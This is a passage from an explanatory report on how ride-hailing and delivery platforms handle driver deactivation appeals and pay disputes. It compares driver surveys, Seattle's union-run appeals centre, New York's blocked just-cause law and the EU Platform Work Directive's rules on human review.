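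According to the same slides, Uber requires neither proof nor corroboration from a person who reports a sexual assault. There is a strong argument for this, since such assaults seldom have witnesses and waiting for proof would leave dangerous drivers on the road. But because the driver must prove innocence, an unsupported report can end a driver's work, and the driver cannot get it back just by denying the report. Many people would accept that for assault. It would be much harder to defend for padded trips, where no passenger's safety is at stake and the company holds most of the records.

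California's Proposition 22, the 2020 ballot measure that let platforms keep treating drivers as contractors, promised drivers an appeal process but set no requirements for it. In April 2026 the drivers' group Rideshare Drivers United sued Uber, alleging that it had failed to provide one. Uber replied that its process is clear and called the lawsuit a "publicity stunt". The court will have to judge that process without a standard from the measure.

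### How long it takes and what the driver gets back

In Colorado, a platform normally has 14 days to answer an appeal. WageIndicator's *Real stories of unfair deactivation* quotes an Uber spokesperson who claimed that 99% of appeals are resolved within three days. A quick rejection would also count as resolved. The same article describes a courier, Steve McDougall, whose successful appeal took several months. Both can be true, because if a platform handled 100,000 appeals a year, the remaining 1% would be 1,000 appeals.

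A driver who wins an appeal usually recovers the account but not the lost earnings. Colorado's clause on successful challenges requires the platform to reactivate the driver within 24 hours and does not mention back pay. A driver who normally works 40 hours a week and wins after two weeks has lost about £1,500 before running costs, based on the Oxford study's average of £19.06 an hour.

Human Rights Watch interviewed Lucy M., a courier for the Texan delivery company Favor, which had accused her of not completing a delivery. She sent photographs and location data, and Favor restored her account a week later. Her case would count as a success in statistics on appeals, even though she had fallen behind on her rent by then.

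### What the driver surveys found

The lowest success rates come from New York. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which campaigns for drivers, surveyed 341 deactivated Uber and Lyft drivers. The Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund (AALDEF), a civil rights organisation, analysed the answers and published the results in October 2025. Wishnia reports that 95% of the 154 drivers who had appealed to Uber were still deactivated, as were 98% of the 86 who had appealed to Lyft. About eight Uber drivers and two Lyft drivers had regained access.

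Many of these drivers also had little to base an appeal on. Among those who lost their accounts over customer complaints, 42% at Uber and 33% at Lyft said the company had not told them when the incident happened. AALDEF stresses that most were experienced and highly rated, and 74% of the Uber drivers had ratings of at least 4.8 out of 5. High ratings are weak evidence of innocence, though, because Uber averages a driver's last 500 ratings, so one serious incident would barely change the average.

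For *Driven Out By AI*, the advocacy group Action Center on Race and the Economy (ACRE) surveyed 727 drivers across the United States whom platforms had deactivated in the previous five years. According to Wilkins, 85% had received no warning and 15% no reason. Uber responded that it always tells drivers the reason and that its review process is "human-led". ACRE's summary calls the appeals process "broken" but doesn't give a success rate or explain how the group found its respondents. Because the survey covers deactivations over five years, some of the answers also describe procedures that Uber has since changed.

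*Fired by An App* (2023), by Rideshare Drivers United and the Asian Law Caucus, surveyed 810 current and former drivers in California between April and July 2022. The two groups recruited drivers through Rideshare Drivers United's members, community organisations and Facebook advertisements. Two-thirds of respondents had lost access at some point, often temporarily, but the groups acknowledge that drivers with a deactivation to report may have been more eager to take part.

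Of all deactivated drivers, including those who never appealed, 10% at each company had appealed successfully. At Uber, another 9% had appealed and heard nothing, and 9% had received an answer but felt that the company had not seriously considered their case. If these categories don't overlap and cover everyone who appealed, 10 out of every 28 appeals succeeded, or 36%. The same calculation for Lyft gives 45%. Both figures would be lower if the categories leave out some people who appealed, but the success rate among those who appealed was probably still well above 10%.

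Human Rights Watch found the highest share of deactivated workers who reported being cleared among the worker surveys. It questioned 127 platform workers in Texas between December 2022 and March 2023, recruiting them online and through flyers in places such as restaurants and airports. Forty had been deactivated at least once, and nearly half of those said the company had eventually cleared them.

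This sample was open to anyone who had worked for a ride-hailing or delivery app for at least a month, so it could include people who had returned to work after a brief block. The question also covered everyone the company cleared, whether or not they had appealed. Human Rights Watch warns that the results don't represent Texan platform workers in general. Even a random sample of 40 people would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

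Companies rarely report how often appeals succeed, but Uber's Minnesota slides give one figure. Somali Community Resettlement Services, a local non-profit, submitted 51 cases directly to Uber's review team in 2023, and Uber reactivated about six of the drivers, or around 12%.

| Who reported the figure | Who was counted | Share restored or cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AALDEF, via Wishnia | 86 drivers who appealed to Lyft | 2% |
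| AALDEF, via Wishnia | 154 drivers who appealed to Uber | 5% |
| Rideshare Drivers United | Deactivated Californian drivers, including those who never appealed | 10% |
| Uber | 51 cases from a Minnesota non-profit | About 12% |
| Human Rights Watch | 40 Texan workers ever deactivated | Nearly half |
| Independent Drivers Guild, via Wishnia | Cases the Guild opened in one year | 90% |

### The dispute over the Guild's 90%

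The last row gives the Guild's response to the AALDEF survey. Its president, Brendan Sexton, said that more than 4,000 New York drivers had returned to work in the previous year through the Guild's process, or "90% of all cases opened". He suggested that the survey's organisers had fallen victim to "some kind of fraud". Lyft said the findings were not "grounded in reality", and Uber said fewer than 2% of its drivers in the city had been permanently deactivated in the first half of 2025.

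Both sides had a stake in the argument. The Alliance was campaigning for a city bill to ban deactivation without good cause. The Guild opposed the bill as a threat to the procedure it had built with Uber. The Alliance regards the Guild as a company union.

Uber's 2% is the share of drivers who lose their accounts, so it doesn't show how many get them back, but it helps in interpreting the Guild's number. Wishnia estimates that 2% would be about 1,500 drivers in six months, or roughly 3,000 in a year. If the previous year was similar, the Guild reinstated more drivers than Uber permanently removed, so its caseload must have included other cases, such as Lyft drivers, older removals or less serious blocks.

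Comments from Uber and the Guild support this. Uber could not confirm the 4,000 figure but said that the Guild submits cases more than a year old. A Guild spokesperson said that drivers often face a "permanent" deactivation over a late vehicle inspection or missing licence paperwork, and can return once they fix the problem. They added that deactivations over false accusations by passengers are harder to overturn.

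A caseload like that can produce a high overall reinstatement rate even if drivers who contest an accusation usually fail. Suppose that 880 of 1,000 cases are paperwork problems, and 99% of those drivers, or 871, return. If the other 120 drivers deny an accusation and only a quarter succeed, 30 more return. The overall reinstatement rate is then about 90%, although drivers who dispute an accusation have only a 25% chance of returning.

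The survey may be just as unrepresentative in the other direction, because reinstated drivers are back at work and may ignore a survey about deactivation. If 300 of 1,000 appeals succeed, the true success rate is 30%. But if one in 100 of the reinstated drivers responds, and one in ten of the 700 who are still locked out, the survey will contain three successful drivers and 70 unsuccessful ones, which suggests a success rate of 4%.

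Nobody has published the Guild's cases by type or the survey's response rates, so these numbers are only illustrations. They show that the 5% and the 90% don't contradict each other. Neither is a good estimate of Samira's chances, because there is no separate success rate for drivers who contest an accusation of fraud.

### What a reversal rate can prove

Better sampling would produce a reliable reversal rate, the share of appeals that change the original decision. Like the override rate, it would still not show how many mistakes the reviewers missed.

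Suppose platforms A and B each receive 1,000 appeals and reverse 40 wrong decisions, a success rate of 4%. Those 40 were the only wrong decisions at A, but 400 were wrong at B, so 360 of B's appellants remain wrongly locked out.

In general,

reversal rate = w × c + (1 − w) × f,

where w is the share of appealed decisions that were wrong, c is the share of those that reviewers reverse, and f is the share of correct decisions that they reverse by mistake. One published number cannot settle three unknowns.

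If reviewers never reinstate a guilty driver, f is zero and the share of wrong decisions is at least the reversal rate. On that assumption, Human Rights Watch had some reason to read its result as a sign of frequent errors, because a company that clears nearly half of the people it blocked has blocked many of them wrongly. The reasoning fails for paperwork problems, because a driver who renews an expired licence gets the account back even though the original block was correct. Colorado's statute distinguishes drivers who did not break the rules from drivers who have since fixed the problem, and separate totals for the two would make any reversal rate far more informative.

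An independent examiner would have to re-decide a random sample of rejected appeals to tell platform A from platform B. None of A's 960 rejections was wrong, but 360 of B's 960 were (37.5%). If the examiner could recognise the mistakes, 20 files would be enough, because the chance of picking 20 of B's rejections without finding a wrong one is below one in 10,000. A similar sample of accepted appeals would show how often reviewers reinstate drivers who did break the rules.

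Appeal success rates leave out workers who never appeal. In the Californian survey, 40% of deactivated Uber drivers said the company had not given them enough information on how to appeal. Others decide it isn't worth the trouble. Human Rights Watch describes Sandra C., who worked for the grocery service Shipt. The company told her that more than 10% of her deliveries were late, but her screenshots showed one late delivery in over 60. She took the required online course because that seemed easier than appealing. Shipt then deactivated her for not completing the course, and she had to take it twice more to get her account back.

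Chicago keeps public records of rideshare deactivations. ABC7 Chicago's *Uber deactivation blunder* (2026) reports that the share for allegedly fraudulent information or documents rose from just under 20% in 2024 to almost 32% in 2025 and more than 41% so far in 2026. The city's data do not separate valid deactivations from mistaken ones, so the rise could reflect more forgery, stricter software or more errors.

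### What happens when a worker disputes pay

Most of these stages have no equivalent for pay. A driver who is offered a low fare gets no notice of a decision and no stated reason, and Uber's Review Center deals with lost access to the app or to particular kinds of work. A driver can contact support about a missing payment or a specific charge. For example, a driver who claims a cleaning fee has to send clear photographs, a receipt and accurate trip details. An agent can check those against the company's rules and pay the fee.

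In such a claim, the driver asks the company to apply its pay rules correctly. Drivers generally have no comparable way to argue that the rules themselves set pay too low. Human Rights Watch found that all seven companies it studied, including Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Amazon Flex, set pay on their own and gave workers no way to negotiate it.

Disputing a payment can also be risky. Uber's American policy lists "disputing charges for fraudulent or illegitimate reasons" among the kinds of fraud that can lead to deactivation. Uber also reserves the right to deduct trip prices, promotions and other sums if it suspects improper behaviour. Platforms need some protection against false claims, and there is no public evidence that Uber uses this rule against honest ones. But Uber decides whether a claim against it is legitimate, so a driver who has read about Sawadogo might not dispute a missing £5.

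Low ratings can also reduce workers' pay, though less obviously. Isabel H., a Shipt worker in Houston, told Human Rights Watch that after a one-star rating she received fewer orders, mostly ones nobody else wanted. She needed two weeks to recover. Shipt lets workers contest a low rating through an online form, but Human Rights Watch could not establish how thoroughly the company investigates. If a challenge succeeds, it protects future offers but does not replace the income the worker has already lost.

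A guaranteed minimum would make some pay complaints much easier to decide, because the reviewer could compare the driver's pay with a set amount. Proposition 22 guarantees Californian drivers 120% of the minimum wage for the time they spend on trips or deliveries. If the minimum wage were $15, a driver with 20 hours of active time should receive at least $360. The Rideshare Drivers United lawsuit alleges that Uber does not give drivers enough earnings information to check this.

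Colorado also requires companies to disclose how much of each fare they keep. Uber challenged that law as compelled speech but moved to drop the case in November 2025 after a settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Settles Challenge to Colorado Driver Pay Disclosure Law* (2025). A driver like Khurram could use the disclosure to see how a fare was split, but a reviewer would still have no standard for judging the split.

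There appear to be no public statistics on how often workers win pay disputes. The driver surveys give figures for deactivation appeals but not for pay disputes, and Uber's published policies contain no totals for payment claims received, accepted or refused. The remaining evidence consists of scattered individual accounts, like Mehmet's complaints about unpaid miles, and some large legal claims. California's Justice Department and three cities are suing Uber over thousands of wage-theft claims that predate Proposition 22, and the deadline for a trial is December 2027. Neither kind of evidence can show whether support agents usually fix missing payments, and the 5% from New York should not be used as an estimate for pay disputes.

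### Why workers may not contest low pay

Figures are lacking even though drivers care about pay. Nicole Moore, president of Rideshare Drivers United, told CalMatters that new members' first concern is pay and their second is deactivation. But a deactivated driver has a strong reason to appeal, while an underpaid driver can usually earn more by taking the next job. Ten minutes spent on a complaint costs a British driver about £3.18 in working time at the Oxford study's hourly average, so disputing an 80p shortfall loses money even if the driver wins.

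The worker also has to notice the problem, which takes records that few people keep. Human Rights Watch (2025) argues that without transparency workers find it "extremely difficult" to challenge decisions about their pay. Savannah L., who delivered for Instacart in Houston, did keep records, logging more than 1,500 orders over 126 weeks. She averaged $25.84 an hour while shopping and delivering, but $14.89 once waiting time was included. Her spreadsheet was strong evidence that the work paid badly, but it did not identify any order that Instacart had paid incorrectly.

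Workers may also react less strongly when the decision comes from a machine. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 382 people in the video game Minecraft. Each participant had three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. Participants then rated how fair the evaluation was and reported their motivation before the next attempt.

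Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI manager that followed rules based on progress through the task paid 18 cents, about 40% less, but its workers felt no less fairly treated and were just as motivated. A second AI manager, trained on crowdworkers' assessments of recorded games, paid 11 cents, and its workers felt less fairly treated and were less motivated. The two AI managers also judged performance differently, so the experiment can't show whether the lower pay or the different judgement caused the reaction.

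Dong and colleagues warn that algorithms which seem impartial could enable "silent exploitation", but their results also allow a simpler explanation. Workers rated their own skill before starting. The rule-based AI was much less likely than human managers to rate them above their own assessment, but there was no clear evidence that it was more likely to rate them below it. Many workers rated by the AI therefore missed a generous rating they had never expected. They could not talk to each other and had no way of knowing what a human manager would have paid.

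That explanation does not account for everything. When workers did receive a worse rating than they had given themselves, the gap affected their sense of fairness less if the rule-based AI had rated them than if a human had. This weaker reaction did not clearly appear in another group, where human managers saw the same AI's recommendations before deciding. Workers may therefore be more likely to feel wronged when a person is involved, even if software shaped the decision.

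The experiment measured feelings and motivation, and gave participants no procedure for complaining. It lasted about 40 minutes, and the participants were mostly young men who weren't relying on the money for rent. Drivers have months to become suspicious and, unlike the participants, can compare offers on two phones side by side.

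## Appeals with outside representation or an independent judge

In 2021 a couple from Gambia bought a $50,000 car in Seattle to take turns driving for a ride-hailing company. The company closed the account for "fraudulent documents". The couple found that a mechanic had written the wrong model year on the inspection form, so they uploaded a corrected form and explained the mistake in an internal appeal. The company replied that its decision was final. The husband then went to the Drivers Union, which raised the case with the company, and the company reinstated the account and apologised. The union included the case in its first report to the city.

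The couple had sent the corrected form before the union got involved. But a Seattle ordinance in force from 1 July 2021 had given drivers the right to challenge a deactivation before an arbitrator the company did not control. It was the first American law to do so, according to *Deactivation with and without Representation*. The city contracted the Drivers Union to run a Driver Resolution Center and represent drivers. The company settled the couple's case informally, but it now had to consider that an arbitrator might overrule it.

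### What the company no longer controls

A representative can often find out what the accusation is. One driver from Afghanistan lost his account without explanation. The union's lawyers learned that the company had linked him to a driving incident on a weekday, and he could show that he had been driving only at weekends. A Somali driver spent five months asking for a reason before the company blamed customer complaints. When the union requested his file, it found that the cause was a documentation problem.

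The union supplied these examples itself and presumably chose good ones. It also reports that companies gave less information over time, often citing only a "violation of community guidelines" with no date or incident. Drivers had to fight for the details even though they had a legal right to challenge the decision.

The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Under Uber's 2023 standard for internal appeals, drivers mostly had to prove their innocence. Under a later agreement with Washington State, Uber must instead show just cause, meaning a fair reason for the removal that it can support.

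Suppose 100 drivers dispute accusations, and in 30 of those cases nobody can tell whether the driver or the passenger is telling the truth. If half of the 30 drivers are innocent, making drivers prove their innocence keeps 15 innocent people out of work, while making the company prove its case puts 15 guilty drivers back on the road. A better arbitrator might reduce the number of unclear cases, but whichever side has the burden of proof would still lose the rest.

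Seattle also required companies to compensate drivers for wrongful removals, whereas in an ordinary internal appeal only the driver loses money from a delay. According to *FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), the rules based compensation on the driver's average daily earnings in the 12 weeks before removal, plus 12% interest. If the company neither supplied earnings records nor accepted the driver's own, the rate was a flat $200 a day.

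Claiming that money requires paperwork, so Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built a tool for the union that collects drivers' past earnings and calculates what they have lost. The tool could prepare a report in about two minutes, compared with two to three hours by hand. The union's lawyers could also use the records to check information from the platform. Some drivers were reluctant to connect their accounts, though, because doing so triggered security warnings from the platforms.

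### The Seattle results

*Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023) is the main study of Seattle's system. The three University of Washington researchers analysed 1,420 cases handled between July 2021 and January 2023, surveyed 134 drivers by telephone and held focus groups with 16. Drivers Union organisers helped them reach drivers, but the university and the think tank New America paid for the work.

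About 80% of the drivers the union assisted got their accounts back, according to *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023). The median suspension for those drivers was 111 days. Over half of all cases concerned minor issues, such as an expired licence, a scan sent instead of an original document, or a false result in an automated background check. About 44% involved passenger or vehicle safety, which covered passenger complaints, reports of reckless driving and refusals to carry someone with a service animal.

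Paperwork problems cannot explain the whole 80% reinstatement rate. If assisted drivers had the same mix of cases, and all of the 56% with a minor issue were reinstated, the remaining 24 percentage points must have come from safety cases, so at least 55% of drivers with a safety case would also have returned. This suggests that many complaints did not justify permanent removal, though it doesn't prove that all of these drivers were innocent.

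Some of the safety cases involved drivers who were not at fault, such as those hit by a drunk driver. Anwar Abdella, who had driven for Uber for almost ten years, stopped late at night for a passenger who was being sick. He says she and her friend attacked him while he was photographing the damage, and that he drove off without them. The police found he was not at fault and dropped the case. Uber had already deactivated him, and he could not get an answer until the centre helped him in March 2023. Uber reopened his account that August, about eleven months after he lost it.

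It is unclear how much of the difference between Seattle's 80% and the 5% in the New York survey is due to outside representation, because the Seattle study had no comparison group of similar drivers who appealed alone. Drivers decided whether to seek help, and the union may have taken on the stronger cases. In its first six months, it identified 560 deactivations as unwarranted and represented 479 drivers. Some of the drivers with expired documents would have returned to work without help once they renewed them.

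The timing was also unusual, because many drivers had stopped work during the pandemic and were locked out when they returned. King County's permit process was effectively on hold for four months, which added to the documentation problems. An appeals centre might have a very different caseload in a year without such disruption, or in a city with different licensing rules.

The study's 80% figure covers only drivers who had the union's assistance, although Nagaraj Rao and colleagues cite the study as showing that platforms overturn 80% of deactivations on appeal. The figure would also be a poor guide to Samira's chances, because only 0.6% of represented drivers in the union's 2021 caseload, or about three people, faced an allegation that the union classified as fraud.

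The study is still stronger evidence than the driver surveys in one respect, because its cases came from the centre's records and not from drivers who chose to answer a questionnaire. It shows that platforms locked out more than a thousand people, many of them for months, before allowing them back, though it cannot show how many would have returned without the centre.

The 111 days include the time before the driver asked for help, which could be long, so they don't measure the centre's speed. At Seattle's flat rate of $200 a day, 111 days come to $22,200 before interest. In the study's survey, 87% of drivers said they relied on ride-hailing income for basic needs.

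### The difference between white drivers and drivers of colour

In Seattle, platforms deactivated white drivers and drivers of colour at similar rates, but drivers of colour were more likely to get their accounts back. Schwartz and colleagues interpret this as a sign that platforms deactivated drivers of colour more often for problems that could be resolved. If they are right, platforms treated the two groups unequally despite the similar rates, because a white driver would have needed to do something more serious to lose an account.

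Lyft called the method flawed because the study looked only at cases that went through the centre, and drivers could request a review in other ways. This objection is serious, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the platform removes 100 white drivers and 100 drivers of colour, half of each group for paperwork problems and half because of complaints. Forty of the white drivers but only ten of the drivers of colour fix their paperwork directly with the company. Everyone else goes to the centre, which resolves all the paperwork cases and 60% of the complaints.

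The centre would then reinstate 40 of 60 white drivers (67%) and 70 of 90 drivers of colour (78%). The gap appears even though the platform removed both groups for exactly the same reasons.

That explanation would not make the system fair. The researchers found that the companies' own support channels were particularly hard to use for immigrant drivers who do not speak or read English as a first language. If that produced the gap, drivers would still be treated unequally, because only some could correct a mistake without help. Distinguishing the two explanations would require the companies' records of the cases that never reached the centre.

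Passenger complaints may be another source of bias. Many of the sixteen focus-group drivers said they had been deactivated over complaints that were fabricated, retaliatory or racially motivated. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but an investigator might notice a problem that counting complaints would not reveal.

### Washington State's agreement and its exclusions

In 2022 Washington passed a law that replaced Seattle's scheme with a statewide one and guaranteed drivers a minimum payment for each ride. Uber, Lyft and the Drivers Union all backed it. So platforms don't necessarily oppose outside review, at least when it is part of a wider settlement they helped negotiate.

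The Drivers Union runs the statewide resource centre and represents drivers in eligible appeals. Under the 2023 agreement with Uber, a driver can appeal after losing access for at least three days, and the two sides then have 30 days to settle informally. If they fail, Uber must show just cause in a formal process with third-party dispute resolution, according to the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*. The agreement also gives Uber two weeks to answer a driver's request for information and lets drivers recover lost earnings.

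The state law requires the formal panel to include a neutral person whom both sides accept and who has experience resolving disputes. The panel's decisions are binding and can include back pay. A panel like this could have ordered Uber to reinstate Abdella and pay him for the months he lost, which no support agent could do.

However, the agreement excludes deactivations that result from any of the following:

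- sexual harassment or sexual assault
- physical assault
- discrimination or harassment
- fraud
- driving under the influence of drugs or alcohol

There is a reasonable case for treating accusations of assault differently. A passenger may not report an assault if doing so could lead to a hearing with the driver, and reinstating a guilty driver has severe consequences. But drivers who face these accusations have the most to lose if the company is wrong. The scheme would not have covered Sawadogo, the Denver driver whom a passenger falsely accused of drinking.

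The fraud exclusion is harder to justify, because the evidence usually consists of documents and trip records, which an arbitrator can examine without endangering anyone. Samira's case would also be excluded, and perhaps the Gambian couple's, since the platform had called their mistaken form fraudulent. If the company's label decides whether a case can be appealed, the company controls access to the independent judge. The union could prevent this by getting a neutral person to decide whether the label fits before the exclusion applies.

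### Seattle's 2025 law for couriers

Seattle's newer ordinance covers app-based workers such as food and grocery couriers. The council passed it in 2023, and it took effect on 1 January 2025 after a federal judge refused to block it. It requires companies to publish their deactivation policies and normally to give workers 14 days' notice. Uber says it is the only law that prohibits deactivation based solely on customer ratings.

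The Race to the Bottom's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Seattle’s App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance* explains that workers can sue over an unwarranted deactivation. Suing gives them an independent judge but not a lawyer, so a courier who has just lost the income from an app would have to find one or handle the claim alone. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Workers Guide to Deactivation Rights* includes a note on small claims court, where people usually represent themselves.

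Uber and Instacart argued that the ordinance violated their freedom of speech by making them write and publish policies. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed. According to Buchalter's *Franchise Frontlines* (2026), it held that the law mainly regulates the removal of workers, which is business conduct, and that the duty to explain the rules is incidental to that. One judge dissented in part, and the companies asked the court to reconsider.

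Uber also says the ordinance has let problem couriers stay on the platform longer and harmed thousands of orders. That is plausible, since 14 days' notice gives a careless courier 14 more days of deliveries. But judging the rule also requires counting the good couriers who kept their accounts because of it.

### New York's blocked law

New York City tried to give Uber and Lyft drivers similar protection with Local Law 52 of 2026. The City Council passed it in January, overriding a veto by the outgoing mayor, Eric Adams, who had warned that it would create an expensive new bureaucracy. Under the law, Uber and Lyft could remove a driver only for just cause, for a genuine economic reason or because another law required it, and would normally have to give 14 days' notice. Drivers could challenge a removal through the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection or in court, and those removed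 since 2019 could seek reinstatement.

Both companies sued in June. On 21 July, a week before the law was due to take effect, Judge Gregory Woods issued a preliminary injunction that stops the city from enforcing it while the lawsuits continue. Wiessner (2026), in *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice*, reports this as a ruling that the law is unconstitutional, but the passage he quotes says only that the companies are "likely to succeed", which is a prediction about the final judgment.

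The ruling rests on the Contracts Clause of the US Constitution, which limits how far states and cities can interfere with existing contracts. Courts first ask whether a law substantially impairs a contract. Woods found that this law probably did, because the contracts had given the companies much wider freedom to end their relationship with drivers. Such a law can still survive if it serves a sufficiently broad public purpose. Woods concluded that this law protected "a narrow class of drivers" and did not serve the wider social or economic interest needed to justify so severe a change.

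Reason's *NYC law could force Uber and Lyft to keep dangerous drivers* (2026) reports that Uber deactivated only about 1% of its drivers and estimates that Uber and Lyft together deactivated just under 900. The city had planned a $73.4 million compliance office, which works out to over $80,000 for each of those drivers, although the office would also have handled older deactivations.

The count of deactivated drivers is a narrow measure of who benefits, though. If 1% is the annual rate and every driver faces the same risk, about one in twenty will be deactivated over five years of driving. Protection against unfair dismissal also matters to drivers who never need it, because they can refuse a dangerous request with less fear of a complaint. Whether that counts as a broad public interest is a legal question, and the outcome of the appeal may depend on the answer.

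#### The safety argument

The companies say the law would force them to keep unsafe drivers, including some accused of sexual misconduct. The bill's exceptions partly address this by letting a company remove a driver immediately for fraud, account sharing or alleged egregious misconduct such as violence, sexual assault or discrimination, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 276* (2024).

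Reason objects that the law defines egregious conduct as an "imminent danger" to others, and that the Council rejected a broader wording. Suppose five passengers separately report a driver for falling asleep at traffic lights. No single report may show an imminent danger, but few people would want to ride with that driver during the notice period. A company worried about losing a dispute over whether the exception applies could leave the driver on the road.

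Wiessner reports that the companies might have to reinstate drivers removed since 2019 solely because those drivers did not receive a notice that no law required at the time. A driver removed for good reason in 2020 could therefore return to work. An independent judge can also make mistakes, and passengers would bear the consequences.

#### The drivers' argument

Drivers answer that a false accusation can end their livelihood before anyone has checked it, and that the company that made the decision is a poor judge of its own mistake. A rule that covered only new removals would not help Ousmane Diallo, a New York driver who told a city hearing that he had been trying to get his account back for seven years, as Khafagy reports.

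They also argue that the threat of deactivation can make the work less safe. Schwartz and colleagues found that fear of deactivation discouraged drivers from reporting unsafe conditions. Abdella said most drivers put up with mistreatment because they have little protection if a passenger complains. Los Deliveristas Unidos, a New York couriers' group, argues that the threat pushes couriers to ride faster and take more orders. If so, a system that removes workers easily may prevent some dangers and create others, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

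The safety objection is much stronger against advance notice than against independent review. A company could suspend a driver immediately, as Washington's system allows, and still have to prove its case to an arbitrator within a few weeks and pay the driver's lost earnings if it failed. This would take a sleepy driver off the road at once while giving an innocent driver a realistic chance of reinstatement. An arbitrator might still reinstate someone wrongly, but any appeals system has to accept some risk of that.

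#### The appeal and a second lawsuit

The dispute is now before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, and a group of unions and workers' rights advocates has urged the court to lift the injunction. The injunction was still in force on 6 November 2026, according to *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* (Lebowitz, 2026).

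Local Law 34, a separate law for delivery workers, is due to take effect in January 2027. It would require companies to give a reason for removing a worker, to use lesser penalties first and to accept an independent appeals process. Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued on 28 October to stop the law, and the city has promised to defend it.

The companies say that the law would interfere with their business judgment and endanger customers. They also object to disclosing details because, as Uber has argued elsewhere, a courier might identify the customer who complained or learn how to evade fraud detection. Letting only the arbitrator see confidential evidence would reduce both risks, but the courier would still struggle to answer an accusation they had not read.

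According to Lebowitz, Instacart deactivated about 600 workers in a year, or 5% of its New York workforce, and Amazon deactivated about 2,100, or 2.9%. Amazon calls deactivations rare. Both rates are well above the 1% that Woods considered for Uber, so the argument that the law helps only a few people should be weaker here.

The rulings in Seattle and New York do not contradict each other, because the Ninth Circuit dealt with free speech and Woods dealt with existing contracts. Neither decision binds the other court. A similar law in another city would need to survive both kinds of challenge. A rule that applied only to new contracts would be easier to defend under the Contracts Clause but would help current drivers much less.

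### What an arbitrator could do about pay

An arbitrator can decide whether Samira padded her trips and whether removing her was a fair response. But an arbitrator needs a legal standard to judge whether a pay rule is fair, and replacing Uber's employee with a neutral person does not provide one.

Seattle had such a standard for ride-hailing, and the Drivers Union helped dozens of drivers check their pay records against it and complain to the city when the amounts looked wrong. Minnesota's 2024 law sets a minimum of $1.28 a mile and $0.31 a minute. For a trip of 6.5 miles and 25 minutes, the minimum is $8.32 plus $7.75, or $16.07. If the platform paid $14, an arbitrator could order it to pay the missing $2.07 without knowing anything about the algorithm.

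Khurram would also have had a case under Minnesota's rate. He would be owed at least $153 for the 120 miles in one direction alone, before any payment for time. That is more than his £90 at any recent exchange rate.

A rate for miles and minutes does not address unpaid waiting, which caused most of the fall in hourly pay in the Oxford data. New York City's formula for ride-hailing also accounts for utilisation, the share of drivers' working time spent carrying passengers. When busy time falls from 60% to 53% of working hours, as it did in the Oxford data, pay per busy hour has to rise by about 13% to keep drivers' hourly income the same. An arbitrator could enforce an adjustment like that, but only because the city had already decided who should pay for waiting time.

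Companies have also fought pay standards. In 2023 a judge rejected an attempt by Uber, DoorDash and Grubhub to block New York's minimum of almost $18 an hour for delivery workers (Axios, *Uber, DoorDash lose effort to block NYC minimum wage increase for workers*, 2023). Collective agreements could also set rates above the legal minimum and name the person who settles disputes about them. *The Tip of the Spear* (2026), an Oxford thesis on American ride-hailing, notes that recent laws have given hundreds of thousands of Uber and Lyft drivers bargaining rights.

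A minimum still lets the company decide any pay above it. If the software offers one driver $18 and another $22 for the Minnesota trip, both offers meet the minimum. The first driver may suspect that the software offered him less because it predicted he would accept it, and an arbitrator with full access to the data might confirm this. Without a law or agreement against setting pay that way, the arbitrator would have no ground for ordering the company to pay him the $4 difference.

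## What statutes now require of reviewers and employers

Arbitrators and in-house reviewers can only apply rules set by legislation or a collective agreement. The most detailed rules for in-house reviewers are in the European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. The EU's AI Act will add duties for employers generally a year later, and Britain, Colorado and California have each taken a different approach. The laws differ most on whether an employer could comply without ever changing a wrong decision.

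### What a platform must tell its workers

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to fully automated decisions. The Platform Work Directive covers any automated system that platforms use to "take or support" decisions with significant effects on workers, and it lists the pricing of individual jobs among those decisions. The fourth driver in the 2023 Amsterdam case could not demand an explanation because Uber had held an interview. Under the directive, that driver could have had both an interview and an explanation.

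Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers, in plain written language, which decisions their systems take or support. Platforms must name the main parameters, state their relative importance, and explain how the worker's data or behaviour influences the result. They must also give their grounds for suspending or closing accounts or refusing payment. Workers get a short version of this information by their first working day, another before any change that affects their working conditions, and a full version on request.

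This could settle some of the drivers' suspicions about pay. If refusing low-paying trips is one of the main factors that lower a driver's later offers, the platform has to say so. But Article 9 does not mention the passenger's fare or the take rate, so a driver could know every major input and still not know what share of the fare the platform kept.

The directive also doesn't ban using a worker's past acceptances to set pay, which drivers suspect platforms do. Article 7 prohibits other practices, such as processing data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or collecting data while the worker is off the job. A platform could disclose that it uses past acceptances to set pay and continue doing so, which is why Dubal wanted a ban and not just more transparency.

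A less noticed part of Article 9 may help more with pay. Workers can have the platform send their work data, including ratings, directly to a third party for free. A union could use this right to pool records from thousands of drivers, compared with 258 in the Oxford study.

### Staff with the power to override

Article 10 requires platforms to oversee their systems and to evaluate, at least every two years, how individual decisions affect workers. Workers' representatives take part in the evaluation and receive information about it. If the evaluation shows that decisions have infringed workers' rights, or that there is a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act to prevent such decisions in future, if appropriate by changing the system or switching it off.

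With two years between evaluations, a fraud rule that wrongly blocks ten drivers a week, introduced just after one evaluation, would block about 1,040 before the next was due. The directive also lets platforms choose how to evaluate, so they do not have to estimate how many decisions were wrong, plant known errors in the review queue or count successful appeals.

The staffing rules are more relevant to Daniel's problems. Platforms must have "sufficient human resources" for oversight, and the people who do it must have the necessary competence, training and authority, including authority to override the software. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing this work.

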